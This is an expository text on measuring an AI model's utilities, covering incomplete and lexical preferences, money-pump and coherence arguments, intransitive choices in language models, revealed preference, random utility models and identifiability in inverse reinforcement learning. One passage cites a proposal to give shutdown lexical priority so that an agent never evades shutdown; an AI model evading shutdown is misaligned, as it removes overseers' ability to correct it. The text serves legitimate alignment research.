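Even when the assistant weighs outcomes by their stated chances, its choices give a partial report (B) a single utility of 0.8 only if its preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The rank-dependent assistant discussed earlier is an exception, because it violates independence but still has a determinate utility function, which an observer can recover with the trade-off method. Violations of the other axioms change what there is to recover.

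### Gaps in an agent's preferences

An assistant can choose either B or a gamble that gives a full report (A) with some probability and no report (C) otherwise. It prefers B when the chance of a full report is at most 60%, and the gamble when the chance is at least 90%. In between, it finds neither option at least as good as the other. This is a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

No single utility for B fits these preferences. If B's utility were 0.75, the assistant would prefer an 80% gamble to B, and it doesn't. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory for such agents in which the option an agent prefers must have higher expected utility, but the agent may have no preference between options whose expected utilities differ. Any value for B between 0.6 and 0.9 meets this weaker requirement. In a correction published under the same title,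 Aumann (1964) withdrew one of the theorems as originally stated and showed that it holds under extra conditions, such as when finitely many linear functions define the preferences.

We can do better by using all the suitable functions together. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that if preferences satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, a set of utility functions represents them, given a technical condition on the outcomes that any finite list meets. The agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when it has at least as much expected utility on every function in the set. For this assistant, the functions give A a utility of 1, C a utility of 0 and B every value from 0.6 to 0.9. It is enough to check the two extremes:

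| Choice (C otherwise) | If u(B) = 0.6 | If u(B) = 0.9 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of B or 25% chance of A | 0.30 against 0.25 | 0.45 against 0.25 | The chance of B |
| 50% chance of B or 48% chance of A | 0.30 against 0.48 | 0.45 against 0.48 | The chance of A |
| 60% chance of B or 50% chance of A | 0.36 against 0.50 | 0.54 against 0.50 | None |

Dubra and colleagues also proved that the set is unique in a well-defined sense. Here, a set containing only the two extreme functions represents the same preferences as the full set, because every function in between is a weighted average of those two. But in any set that represents the preferences, B's lowest utility must be 0.6 and its highest 0.9. The assistant's preferences therefore fix these limits, but not an exact ratio of utility differences. If C were the loss of the user's data, an overseer could infer that the assistant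 would accept a risk of up to 10% to turn a partial report into a full one and would refuse a risk of 40% or more. Its preferences would not determine what it does when the risk is between 10% and 40%.

The observer has to know how the utilities of the outcomes vary together, not just the range for each one. Suppose a partial report with one extra source has a utility between 0.61 and 0.91. This range overlaps with B's, but the assistant still prefers the longer report to B if every function in the set gives it 0.01 more utility.

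### Telling a gap from indifference

An assistant offered B or a 75% gamble has to take one of them, so a single choice can't reveal a gap in its preferences, but testing small improvements to the gamble can. If the assistant is indifferent between B and the 75% gamble, it must prefer a 76% gamble to B. If it has a gap, it may still have no preference between B and the gamble when the chance rises to 76%, or even to 85%, although it prefers the 85% gamble to the 75% one.

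We also can't represent the assistant's lack of preference between two options by giving them the same utility. The assistant has no preference between B and a 65% gamble, or between B and an 85% gamble. If the options in each pair had equal utility, the two gambles would be equally good, but the assistant prefers the 85% gamble.

An observer might find that the assistant always takes the 85% gamble over the 65% one but takes B about half the time against either. This suggests a gap, but it could also mean that the assistant has one utility for B and makes larger random errors when it compares a report with a gamble than when it compares two gambles. The test fails if the assistant follows a fixed rule when it has no preference. If the rule is to take the sure option, the assistant will take B until the chance of A reaches 90%, and the observer will conclude that B has a utility of 0.9. The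 observer will get 0.6 if the rule is to take the gamble.

The same problem affects the data developers use to train language models. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that human annotators usually have to pick one of two answers even when they find the two incomparable. They may then choose at random and later reverse their choice, which makes them look irrational to the system learning from them.

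Without completeness, the case for transitivity also weakens. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only Suzumura consistency. If an agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, this condition forbids it to prefer Z to X but allows it to leave X and Z unranked. An agent that leaves them unranked can't be represented even by a set of utility functions of the kind above, because "at least as good on every function" is always transitive.

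### Utilities without a common scale

Continuity fails for the assistant that refuses any risk of losing the user's data (D). We can describe its preferences with two utility functions in a fixed order. The first is −1 for D and 0 for every other outcome. The assistant compares lotteries by the expected value of this function and uses the second only to break ties. Such utilities are called lexical because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next.

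The second function can still assign A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0, so the ratio of 0.8 is still fixed. But no number of better reports makes up for one lost database. The second function's value for D is arbitrary, because the assistant uses that function only when both lotteries have the same chance of D, and D then adds the same amount to each lottery's expected utility.

A finite number of choices can't show that an agent has lexical utilities. Suppose the assistant chooses B over a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of D and otherwise A. On an ordinary scale,

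0.8 > 0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × u(D), so u(D) < −199,999.

The loss could be extremely bad without being infinitely worse than a missing report. Smaller risks would only lower the limit.

Developers may want to build agents of this kind. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving an instruction to shut down lexical priority over the agent's task, so that no amount of success at the task could justify evading shutdown. But an assistant that gave lexical priority to data safety would have to choose a search method with a one-in-a-billion risk to the data over one with a two-in-a-billion risk, even if the safer method never found anything.

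### The argument from exploitation

Many people in AI safety have argued that capable agents will satisfy the axioms because others could exploit them if they didn't. The standard example is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off. Suppose an assistant prefers report X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and will give up a little computing time for each improvement. If it starts with X, it will swap X for Z, Z for Y and Y for X, which leaves it with the original report and less computing time.

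Bales (2023, *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*) traces the general argument to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky and reconstructs it with two main premises. The first is that each axiom is supported by an argument that agents who violate it can be exploited. The second is that AI systems at least as cognitively capable as humans will not be exploitable. If both are true, such systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

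The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents who violate the axioms can be exploited, although people often say that "coherence theorems" show this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms to numerical representations and don't mention exploitation. Dutch book theorems concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's credences rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that undominated policies maximise expected utility for some probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining support for the link between the axioms and exploitation comes from money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how agents choose.

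Thornley mainly objects to the money-pump argument for completeness. Suppose the assistant with the gap holds an 80% gamble. It has no preference between this gamble and B, or between B and a 70% gamble. It may therefore swap the 80% gamble for B, then B for the 70% gamble, and end up with something worse than it started with. But its preferences don't require either swap, so it can avoid the loss by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it has swapped the 80% gamble for B, it then keeps B.

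This policy never makes the assistant act against its preferences, provided that they are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose the policy ruled out B because it was worse than an option the assistant had turned down, and the only alternative was worse than B. By transitivity, the alternative would also be worse than the earlier option, so an assistant that foresaw this would have kept that option. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a related rule, which compares whole plans, and derives conditions under which agents with gaps in their preferences avoid sequences of actions that would foreseeably leave them worse off.

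According to Thornley, the most careful money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, all assume completeness. The policy also complicates measurement, because the assistant's choice between B and a 70% gamble now depends on what it turned down earlier. An observer who records only the options on offer will miss this.

### How much protection the axioms give

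Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if "preference" just means a disposition to choose, but rejects the argument from exploitation for other reasons. One is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The assistant that refuses any risk to the data would give up one source from a full report to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of D, and would give up the same to remove a still smaller chance. This isn't a guaranteed loss, since each trade does make D less likely, though it may look foolish.

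Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid all exploitation. An agent gains nothing from being safe against trades that nobody will ever offer, and people can still exploit an AI system by lying to it or threatening it. Satisfying the axioms exactly can also require more computation than is feasible, and developers could use the same effort to improve the system in other ways. Company boards face strong competition, but many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If one member ranks X over Y over Z, another Y over Z over X, and a third Z over X over Y, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

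*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* suggests that an economy may be another capable system that violates an axiom. People who care about a possible event spend money preparing for it, so they have less influence if it doesn't happen. Adding a chance of the event can therefore change what the economy favours if the event doesn't happen, which violates independence. Economies still get better at producing things over time.

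Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation probably pushes AI systems towards the axioms, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a real risk. This gives an observer only limited support for assuming that an agent satisfies the axioms, because an assistant that chooses consistently between search methods might choose inconsistently between the unusual lotteries an experimenter needs to measure its utilities.

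### Do agents have reason to close the gaps?

John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences need not make dominated choices. Four years later, he and David Lorell retracted this claim in *Why Not Subagents?*, which models such an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto.

Their example is two people sharing a pizza, but the argument also applies to the assistant. Suppose one member values B at 0.6 and the other at 0.9. If the assistant holds a 65% gamble, the first member vetoes a swap to B. If it holds B, the second vetoes a swap to an 85% gamble. The assistant can therefore get stuck with the 65% gamble even though both members prefer the 85% one. The members could agree to give up these vetoes with probabilities chosen so that the assistant ends up with B as often as before, the 65% gamble less often and the 85% gamble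 more often. Both members gain, so the assistant has a reason to commit to more complete preferences.

*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges several weaknesses. The members ignore future offers when they trade but consider them when they make the agreement, and they must agree about which offers are likely. The argument also depends on the veto. Under Thornley's policy, the assistant may swap the 65% gamble for B and then B for the 85% gamble without an agreement, as long as it never returns to something worse.

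One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that planning ahead in this way merely completes the agent's preferences at the start instead of along the way. The agent may then behave as if it had one utility function within a single run. But it could have adopted a different plan, and it might do so on another run. Similarly, if the committee's agreement settles on 0.7 for B, that number depends on which trades the members expected. The original preferences fixed only the range from 0.6 to 0.9.

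### The argument from reflective stability

Another defence does not rely on exploitation. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* considers an agent that appoints a successor before knowing which choice the successor will face. The agent is reflectively stable if, whenever some candidate would bring about the same lotteries as the agent would, the agent appoints such a candidate or gets the same overall result. It is a consequentialist, in the post's sense, if its choices depend only on the list of available lotteries.

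An assistant might choose B over an 80% chance of A, but choose a 20% chance of A over a 25% chance of B, where each lottery gives C otherwise. This violates independence, because the second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of C. The assistant might then appoint a successor that has a 20% chance of facing the first choice.

- In one case, the successor otherwise faces the second choice. Both candidates would take B in the first choice. The candidate that would choose like the assistant in the second produces an overall lottery of 16% A, 20% B and 64% C. The other candidate would take the 25% chance of B, which produces 40% B and 60% C.
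- In another case, the successor otherwise gets a 25% chance of B whatever it does. The candidate that would choose like the assistant takes B in the first choice, which produces 40% B and 60% C. The other would take the 80% gamble, which produces 16% A, 20% B and 64% C.

The assistant faces the same two overall lotteries in both cases. To appoint the candidate like itself, it must choose one lottery in the first case and the other in the second, which it can't do if its choice depends only on the lotteries.

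The post generalises this reasoning to prove that, when there are finitely many outcomes, reflectively stable consequentialists are exactly the agents that maximise the expected value of one utility function, break ties with a second, any remaining ties with a third, and so on. The first function is unique apart from its zero and unit. The result doesn't establish continuity, because the assistant that puts data safety first also passes the test.

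The argument relies heavily on the condition that choices depend only on the available lotteries. This condition excludes Thornley's policy, which considers options the agent has turned down, and it assumes that the agent reduces compound lotteries to simple ones. Ordinary training also doesn't obviously reward an agent for appointing successors like itself. According to the post, people rarely face such choices, but choosing a plan for one's later self may have a similar structure.

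### Must language models have intransitive preferences?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the way large language models produce text prevents them from satisfying the axioms. When a model has to choose between two actions, it gives a probability to each answer. Goldstein assumes that these probabilities come from a consistent set of probabilities for whole rankings of the actions. The first column of numbers below gives his example, in which the model always outputs the more probable answer:

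| Ranking, best first | Goldstein's example | Fixed weights of 3, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| X, Z, Y | 0 | 0.167 |
| Y, X, Z | 0 | 0.25 |
| Y, Z, X | 0.2 | 0.083 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Z, Y, X | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| **Probability of answering X rather than Y** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Probability of answering Y rather than Z** | 0.6 | 0.667 |
| **Probability of answering Z rather than X** | 0.6 | 0.25 |

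The model chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, so a money pump would work on it. The cycle arises in the same way as on the company board, with probabilities in place of votes. No utility function or set of utility functions can represent these choices.

The example shows that cycles are possible. Goldstein makes the stronger claim that a model which spreads its probability over enough rankings is guaranteed to have a cycle somewhere. The last column is a counterexample, in which X, Y and Z have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the probability of each answer is proportional to its weight. All six rankings have some probability, and none has more than a third, but the more probable answer is always the action with the greater weight, so there can be no cycle however many actions we add. This is the model of choice that McFadden published, with fixed average utilities and random error, and Goldstein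 leaves open whether something like it could describe language models. It requires each action to keep the same weight whatever the alternative, and whether language models meet that requirement is a question for experiments.

Language models often sample their answers instead of always giving the most probable one. If a model compares three options in pairs, and chooses within each pair with probabilities proportional to weights of 3, 2 and 1, its three independent answers form a cycle 20% of the time. An observer who attributes the variation to random error could still ascribe transitive preferences to the model.

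Goldstein considers two ways a model could avoid cycles. Its probabilities for different questions could be inconsistent, or it could become nearly certain of each answer. He expects training to prevent both, because a model that predicts varied human text accurately has to remain uncertain. This reasoning is less convincing for models that developers have trained further with rewards. Goldstein treats such training as irrelevant to his argument, but it can change the probabilities, and nothing prevents it from making a model almost certain about particular choices.

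The argument also assumes that the observer asks each question in a new conversation. Within a single conversation, the model can take its earlier answers into account, so if it has chosen X over Y and Y over Z, it can then choose X over Z. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which exists only for one conversation and may have coherent preferences. The observer could then find a utility function for the assistant in one conversation and a different one in the next, but none for the underlying model.

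## Inferring preferences from recorded behaviour

An assistant's preferences may satisfy every axiom and still be hard to discover, because an observer has only a record of what the assistant did. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have developed different methods for inferring preferences from such records. Some methods recover only a ranking of outcomes. Others also recover how far apart the outcomes are in utility, but they use the agent's errors rather than its choices over lotteries.

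### Finite records of choices

Someone who buys basket X when basket Y would have cost no more reveals that they find X at least as good as Y. If more is always better and Y would have cost less, they reveal that they strictly prefer X, because they could have bought Y and something extra. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function that increases with every good fits a finite list of purchases if and only if these revealed preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

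The same reasoning applies to an assistant that has to budget its time. Suppose it has 12 minutes per report to find sources and check claims. On Monday, finding a source takes one minute and checking a claim takes two. On Tuesday, these times are reversed. If the assistant finds 2 sources and checks 5 claims on Monday, then finds 5 sources and checks 2 claims on Tuesday, its choices form a cycle. On each day, the other day's combination would have taken only 9 minutes, so its choices reveal that it prefers each combination to the other.

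If it instead finds 6 sources and checks 3 claims on Monday, then finds 3 and checks 6 on Tuesday, there is no cycle, because each combination would have taken 15 minutes on the other day. Some utility function therefore fits, but the record doesn't determine which. If s is the number of sources and c is the number of checked claims, the choices maximise s × c, and they also maximise the smaller of s + 2c and 2s + c. These two functions can rank other reports differently. For example, the first gives 12 to a report with four sources and three checked claims and 10 to a report with ten sources and one checked claim, while the second gives them 10 and 12.

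A record of purchases doesn't show how much more an agent prefers one option to another, because if a positive utility function fits the record, its square fits too. Afriat's theorem implies that if some increasing utility function fits a finite list of purchases, a concave one does too, so such a list cannot rule out diminishing returns.

Choices over lotteries show how far apart outcomes are in utility if the axioms hold and the assistant weighs outcomes by their stated chances. An observer can choose each question to halve the interval that contains the matching chance, at which the assistant is indifferent between the lottery and a partial report (B). After seven questions, the interval for B's utility is about 0.008 wide (1/2⁷). If the true figure is 0.8, the interval runs from 0.797 to 0.805.

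The observer cannot infer from these answers the utility of outcomes that the questions left out. For example, a partial report with one invented source might have a utility of 0.79 or −50. With 100 outcomes, 98 of which lie between the best and the worst, the observer needs seven answers for each of the 98, or 686 in total. The observer could ask fewer questions by assuming that utility depends smoothly on a few features, such as length and accuracy, but this assumption could fail for the untested outcomes.

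The procedure also requires every answer to be correct. Suppose the assistant mistakenly takes the gamble in the first question, when the chance of a full report (A) is 50%. The observer then tests only chances below 50%. The assistant correctly chooses B in the remaining six questions, and the observer concludes that B has a utility between 0.492 and 0.5. If the assistant has an independent 5% chance of making a mistake on each question, the chance of seven correct answers is only about 70%.

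### Utilities from error rates

Random utility models treat errors as information. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each time a person considers an option, its apparent value is a fixed average plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

P(X over Y) = Φ([u(X) − u(Y)] / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The logit model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model when it describes choices between pairs, uses a slightly different error distribution:

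P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(X) − u(Y)] / s)),

where s measures the size of the errors. In both models, an agent chooses the better option more reliably when the difference in utility is larger.

Suppose the assistant chooses A over B 75% of the time, and B over no report (C) 98% of the time. In the logit model, utility differences are proportional to the logarithm of the odds. The odds are 3 to 1 and 49 to 1, so the utility difference is log 3 ≈ 1.10 between A and B, and log 49 ≈ 3.89 between B and C. On a scale where C has utility 0 and A has utility 1, B therefore has utility 3.89/4.99 ≈ 0.78. Thurstone's formula gives about 0.75 for the same frequencies.

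Neither calculation involves a lottery, because the assistant chose only between reports it would get for sure. The distances came entirely from how often it made the less common choice. If it had always chosen A over B and B over C, the observer would have learned only the ranking. The scale also depends on the assumed distribution of errors. Choices between A and C can test that assumption. The logit model implies odds of 3 × 49 = 147 to 1 for A over C, or 99.3%, while Thurstone's formula implies 99.7%, so it would take thousands of choices to tell them apart reliably.

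A model can pass this test and still give the wrong distances for choices under risk. Suppose the assistant chooses A over B 98% of the time, and B over C 98% of the time. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, the logit model gives B a utility of 0.5. But if the assistant is indifferent between B and a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C, B should have a utility of 0.8. Perhaps the assistant rarely confuses a full report (A) with a partial one (B) because the difference is easy to see, even though it doesn't matter much to the assistant.

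An observer can check for this by varying the chance of A until the assistant takes the gamble half the time. If the errors favour neither side, the gamble and B then have equal utility, whatever the shape of the errors. If this method gives B a utility of 0.8 and the error rates give it 0.5, the error rates do not measure the utilities that explain the assistant's choices between lotteries. Researchers who fit random utility models to language models need to make the same comparison before they treat the two scales as one.

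### The argument for cardinal feedback

Developers face a similar problem when they train language models on human comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider two choices in which people pick the better response nearly 100% of the time. One is between a response with an obvious spelling error and the same response without it, and the other is between dangerous medical advice and accurate health information. Because the frequencies are nearly the same, the logit model treats the two improvements as equally important. Real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't even show these frequencies.

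A developer might have to choose between a model that fixes a medical error, an improvement worth 100 units of utility, and a model that improves the style of two other responses, worth 0.2 units each. The second model does better on two of the three prompts, but the first is much better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always find the best available model.

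This limit depends on which comparisons the data include, although they describe it as a limit of ordinal data. A preference for one lottery over another is also an ordinal judgement, and von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a cardinal scale from such judgements. With the numbers above, an annotator would be indifferent between one improvement in style for sure and a 0.2% chance of fixing the medical error. The impossibility result therefore does not rule out asking annotators about lotteries that cover several prompts.

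Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much they would pay for each improvement, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on ordinary comparisons. This counts against the view that the logit model already recovers the same strengths of preference, although a model trained on payments has an advantage at predicting them. They also argue that the amounts don't follow the logistic distribution that the Bradley–Terry model implies. That evidence is weaker, because the model assumes a logistic distribution for errors in repeated judgements of one pair, not for values across different pairs. The payments were also hypothetical, and treating them as utilities assumes that every extra dollar is worth the same.

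### Inverse reinforcement learning

An agent that acts over many steps reveals its preferences less directly than one that answers questions. The standard model has a set of states, the actions available in each, and transition probabilities, the chances that each action leads to each possible next state. The agent receives a reward at each step and maximises the expected total, in which a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer the rewards from the transition probabilities and the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

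Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. An observer can exclude constant rewards as uninformative, but many other rewards still fit the recorded behaviour.

Another ambiguity concerns which steps the agent values for their own sake. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with 0 for states where the task has ended. Potential shaping changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

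R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole history, almost all the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). That term depends only on where the agent started, so the best policy stays the same.

Suppose the assistant can answer a question immediately for a reward of 6, or write an outline for a reward of 0 and then a report for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the longer route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the assistant takes it. Now give the outline state a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. The reward for the outline becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the reward for the report becomes 10 − 5 = 5, so the longer route is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The assistant behaves the same way, but under the new rewards it seems to value outlines almost as much as finished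 reports.

### Transition probabilities as extraneous probabilities

Cao and colleagues also determine exactly which rewards fit a policy when the agent gets a bonus, of weight λ, for keeping its choices random. Such an agent follows the logit model in each state, with λ as the size of its errors. Let π(a | s) be the probability that it takes action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that this leads to s′. For any function v from states to numbers, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy with v(s) as the value of being in state s:

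f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The sum covers all possible next states. With three states and four actions in each, the observer has to find 12 rewards but gets only 9 independent numbers from the policy, because the probabilities in each state add to 1. The three missing numbers are the values of the states. Without them, the observer can't tell whether the agent favours an action for its own reward or for the states it leads to.

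The formula also contains T, which the observer has to supply. Cao and colleagues show that the observer can estimate T from a long record by counting how often each action leads to each state. This gives the real frequencies, but the agent's choices depend on what it expects to happen. Suppose the assistant uses a safe search method, which always yields B, exactly as often as a bold one, which yields A or C. The two methods must then have the same value, and the observer finds that the bold one yields A 80% of the time. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, B again seems to have a utility of 0.8. But if the assistant believes that the bold method yields A only 60% of the time, B's utility is 0.6.

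The transition probabilities play the same role as the stated chances in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. The observer supplies them, and the inferred utilities are correct only if the agent weighs outcomes by the same probabilities.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that inferring rewards from behaviour can go badly wrong when each possible result of an action has its own reward. If the bold method succeeds 80% of the time, rewards of 10 for success and 0 for failure average 8. Rewards of 5 for success and 20 for failure also average 8, but they belong to an agent that would rather fail. As long as the probabilities stay the same, both sets of rewards produce the same policy. In a new environment with different probabilities, the inferred reward could be almost anything. The paper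 proves this for every method that uses only information contained in the values of actions.

### Several environments

More environments can remove some of this ambiguity. Suppose the observer can measure the value of the bold method by comparing it with actions whose rewards are already known. The value is 8 when the method succeeds 80% of the time and 5 when it succeeds 50% of the time. If a is the reward for success and c the reward for failure, then

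0.8a + 0.2c = 8 and 0.5a + 0.5c = 5.

The only solution is a = 10 and c = 0, so the assistant does want to succeed.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for agents that follow the logit model and have the same rewards. If the observer knows the policies in two environments whose transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough, the rewards are unique up to an added constant. The unit is also fixed, because they assume the observer knows λ, the size of the errors. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studies two or three environments, observing policies alone always leaves at least one degree of freedom. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the environments are too similar, a small mistake in estimating the policy can produce a large mistake in the rewards.

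Seeing what the assistant does under a different discount factor would settle the question about outlines. With γ = 0.5, the original rewards make the longer route worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the assistant would answer at once and get 6 instead. With the shaped rewards, the longer route is worth 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, so the assistant would still write the outline. But an overseer can't easily change a trained assistant's discount factor.

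The solution also depends on the form of discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers agents that don't discount by a constant factor per step, such as one that gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). In a wide class of environments, for any reward function that fits such an agent's behaviour, there is another that fits equally well but would lead an agent with a constant discount factor to act differently.

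Observing the agent in more environments also doesn't correct every mistake about its beliefs. Suppose the assistant's rewards are 10 for success and 0 for failure, but it always expects half the real success rate. It then values the bold method at 4 when the method succeeds 80% of the time and at 2.5 when it succeeds 50% of the time. Using the real rates, the observer calculates a = 5 and c = 0, which will fit the assistant's values at every other success rate. Doubts about delivery caused the same error with lotteries. An irregular mistake is easier to catch. If the assistant is wrong only about the 80% environment, and thinks the rate there is 60%, the observer calculates a ≈ 6.67 and c ≈ 3.33. The observer will then predict a value of 4 when the success rate is 20%, but the assistant will value the method at 2.

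### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues compare several sources of evidence. They assume unlimited data, a known environment and, where there are errors, a known error size. A partial history is any sequence of one or more steps.

| Evidence | What remains open about the rewards |
|---|---|
| Policy of an agent that takes only best actions, and sometimes takes each of them | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
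| Policy of an agent with logit errors | Potential shaping, and redistribution between the results of an action |
| Error-free comparisons of partial histories | In some environments only the unit, in others everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
| Comparisons of partial histories with logit errors | Nothing, apart from rewards for impossible steps |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole histories | The unit, shaping that shifts every history by the same amount, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |

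Comparisons with errors reveal more than comparisons without them, because the error rates indicate how far apart the options are in utility. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on knowing the exact error distribution and having unlimited data.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that preferences between lotteries fix the total reward of each history up to a positive affine transformation. These preferences show whether the assistant would rather fail, because the observer can offer a history of success and a history of failure separately. But they don't show whether it values outlines for their own sake, because every complete history that starts with the question has the same total under both sets of rewards, and every lottery over these histories has the same expected total. An observer could therefore know the assistant's utility function over whole histories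 without knowing which parts of them it cares about.

### Recovering an agent's beliefs

If we knew the assistant's own probabilities, we could use them instead of the observer's. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recover transition probabilities from an agent's policy, but their method requires knowing the agent's goals. Their agent is given goals, and it achieves any goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals with a probability at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

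The method gives the agent choices between two goals that can't both succeed. Suppose the assistant will use the bold method ten times. It must first press one button to aim for at most k successes, or another to aim for more than k. If the method works 80% of the time, the chance of at most seven successes is 32%, and the chance of at most eight is 62%. A competent assistant therefore aims for more than seven when k is 7, but for at most eight when k is 8. The point where it switches shows that the success rate is near 80%, and longer sequences narrow the estimate. For a true transition probability P, the error is at most

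√(2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)]).

With P = 0.8, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, this is about 4.2 percentage points.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error was low even though the agents failed completely at some goals. They also prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action places no useful bound on the transition probabilities.

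The theorem concerns the real environment, but someone observing the assistant needs to know what the assistant itself expects. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure recovers these expectations if the agent performs nearly as well as possible according to its own model. This assumption is weaker than Savage's axioms because it doesn't require the agent to have a complete ranking of actions.

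Two papers from 2026 relax other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state of their environment. This extension matters for language models that sample their answers. The agent's failure rate must be below one half, and the bound is looser, about 6.6 percentage points for the numbers above. General agents don't perform equally well at everything, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) seeks guarantees for one transition at a time, based on the agent's performance at goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition.

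This suggests a way to measure the assistant's utilities in two stages. The observer could first infer the assistant's expectations from how it behaves on tasks with known goals, then use those expectations to infer what it wants when nobody has assigned it a goal. The two stages need different behaviour, because the observer has to know the assistant's goals to infer its expectations, and its expectations to infer its goals. The observer would also have to assume that the assistant pursues the goals it is assigned, and that it relies on the same expectations when it pursues its own.

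That last assumption may fail if beliefs and goals aren't separate inside the agent. One commenter in the forum discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argues that an agent can act as if it first works out probabilities and then maximises expected utility, even if it has no separate part for each task. Richens and colleagues likewise say their theorem shows only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

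### Goals and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner can be perfectly rational or have any kind of bias, and the observer has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

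Without assumptions about how an agent plans, its behaviour puts no restriction on its reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. For example, a perfect maximiser of R acts the same as a perfect minimiser of −R. An assistant that always produces the best report it can might prefer good reports and plan well, or it might prefer bad reports and plan as badly as possible. Observing it in more environments doesn't help, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour in all of them.

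The same ambiguity arises in less extreme cases. If the assistant chooses B over an 85% chance of A, it may value B highly, or it may weight the chance of A at less than 85%.

Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not identify its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. In any reasonable programming language, negating both adds very little to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish R from −R. It can also favour an absurd explanation, that the agent cares about nothing and simply follows its policy. Any program that produces an explanation of the policy can be extended slightly to produce this one, so it is nearly as simple as the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of human goals and biases would be much longer, since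 it has to specify, for example, how strongly each irrelevant number influences what people will pay.

The claim that the realistic account is longer is a conjecture, and the results depend on what counts as a reasonable language. The argument about R and −R requires much weaker assumptions, because a minus sign adds little to the length of a description in almost any language.

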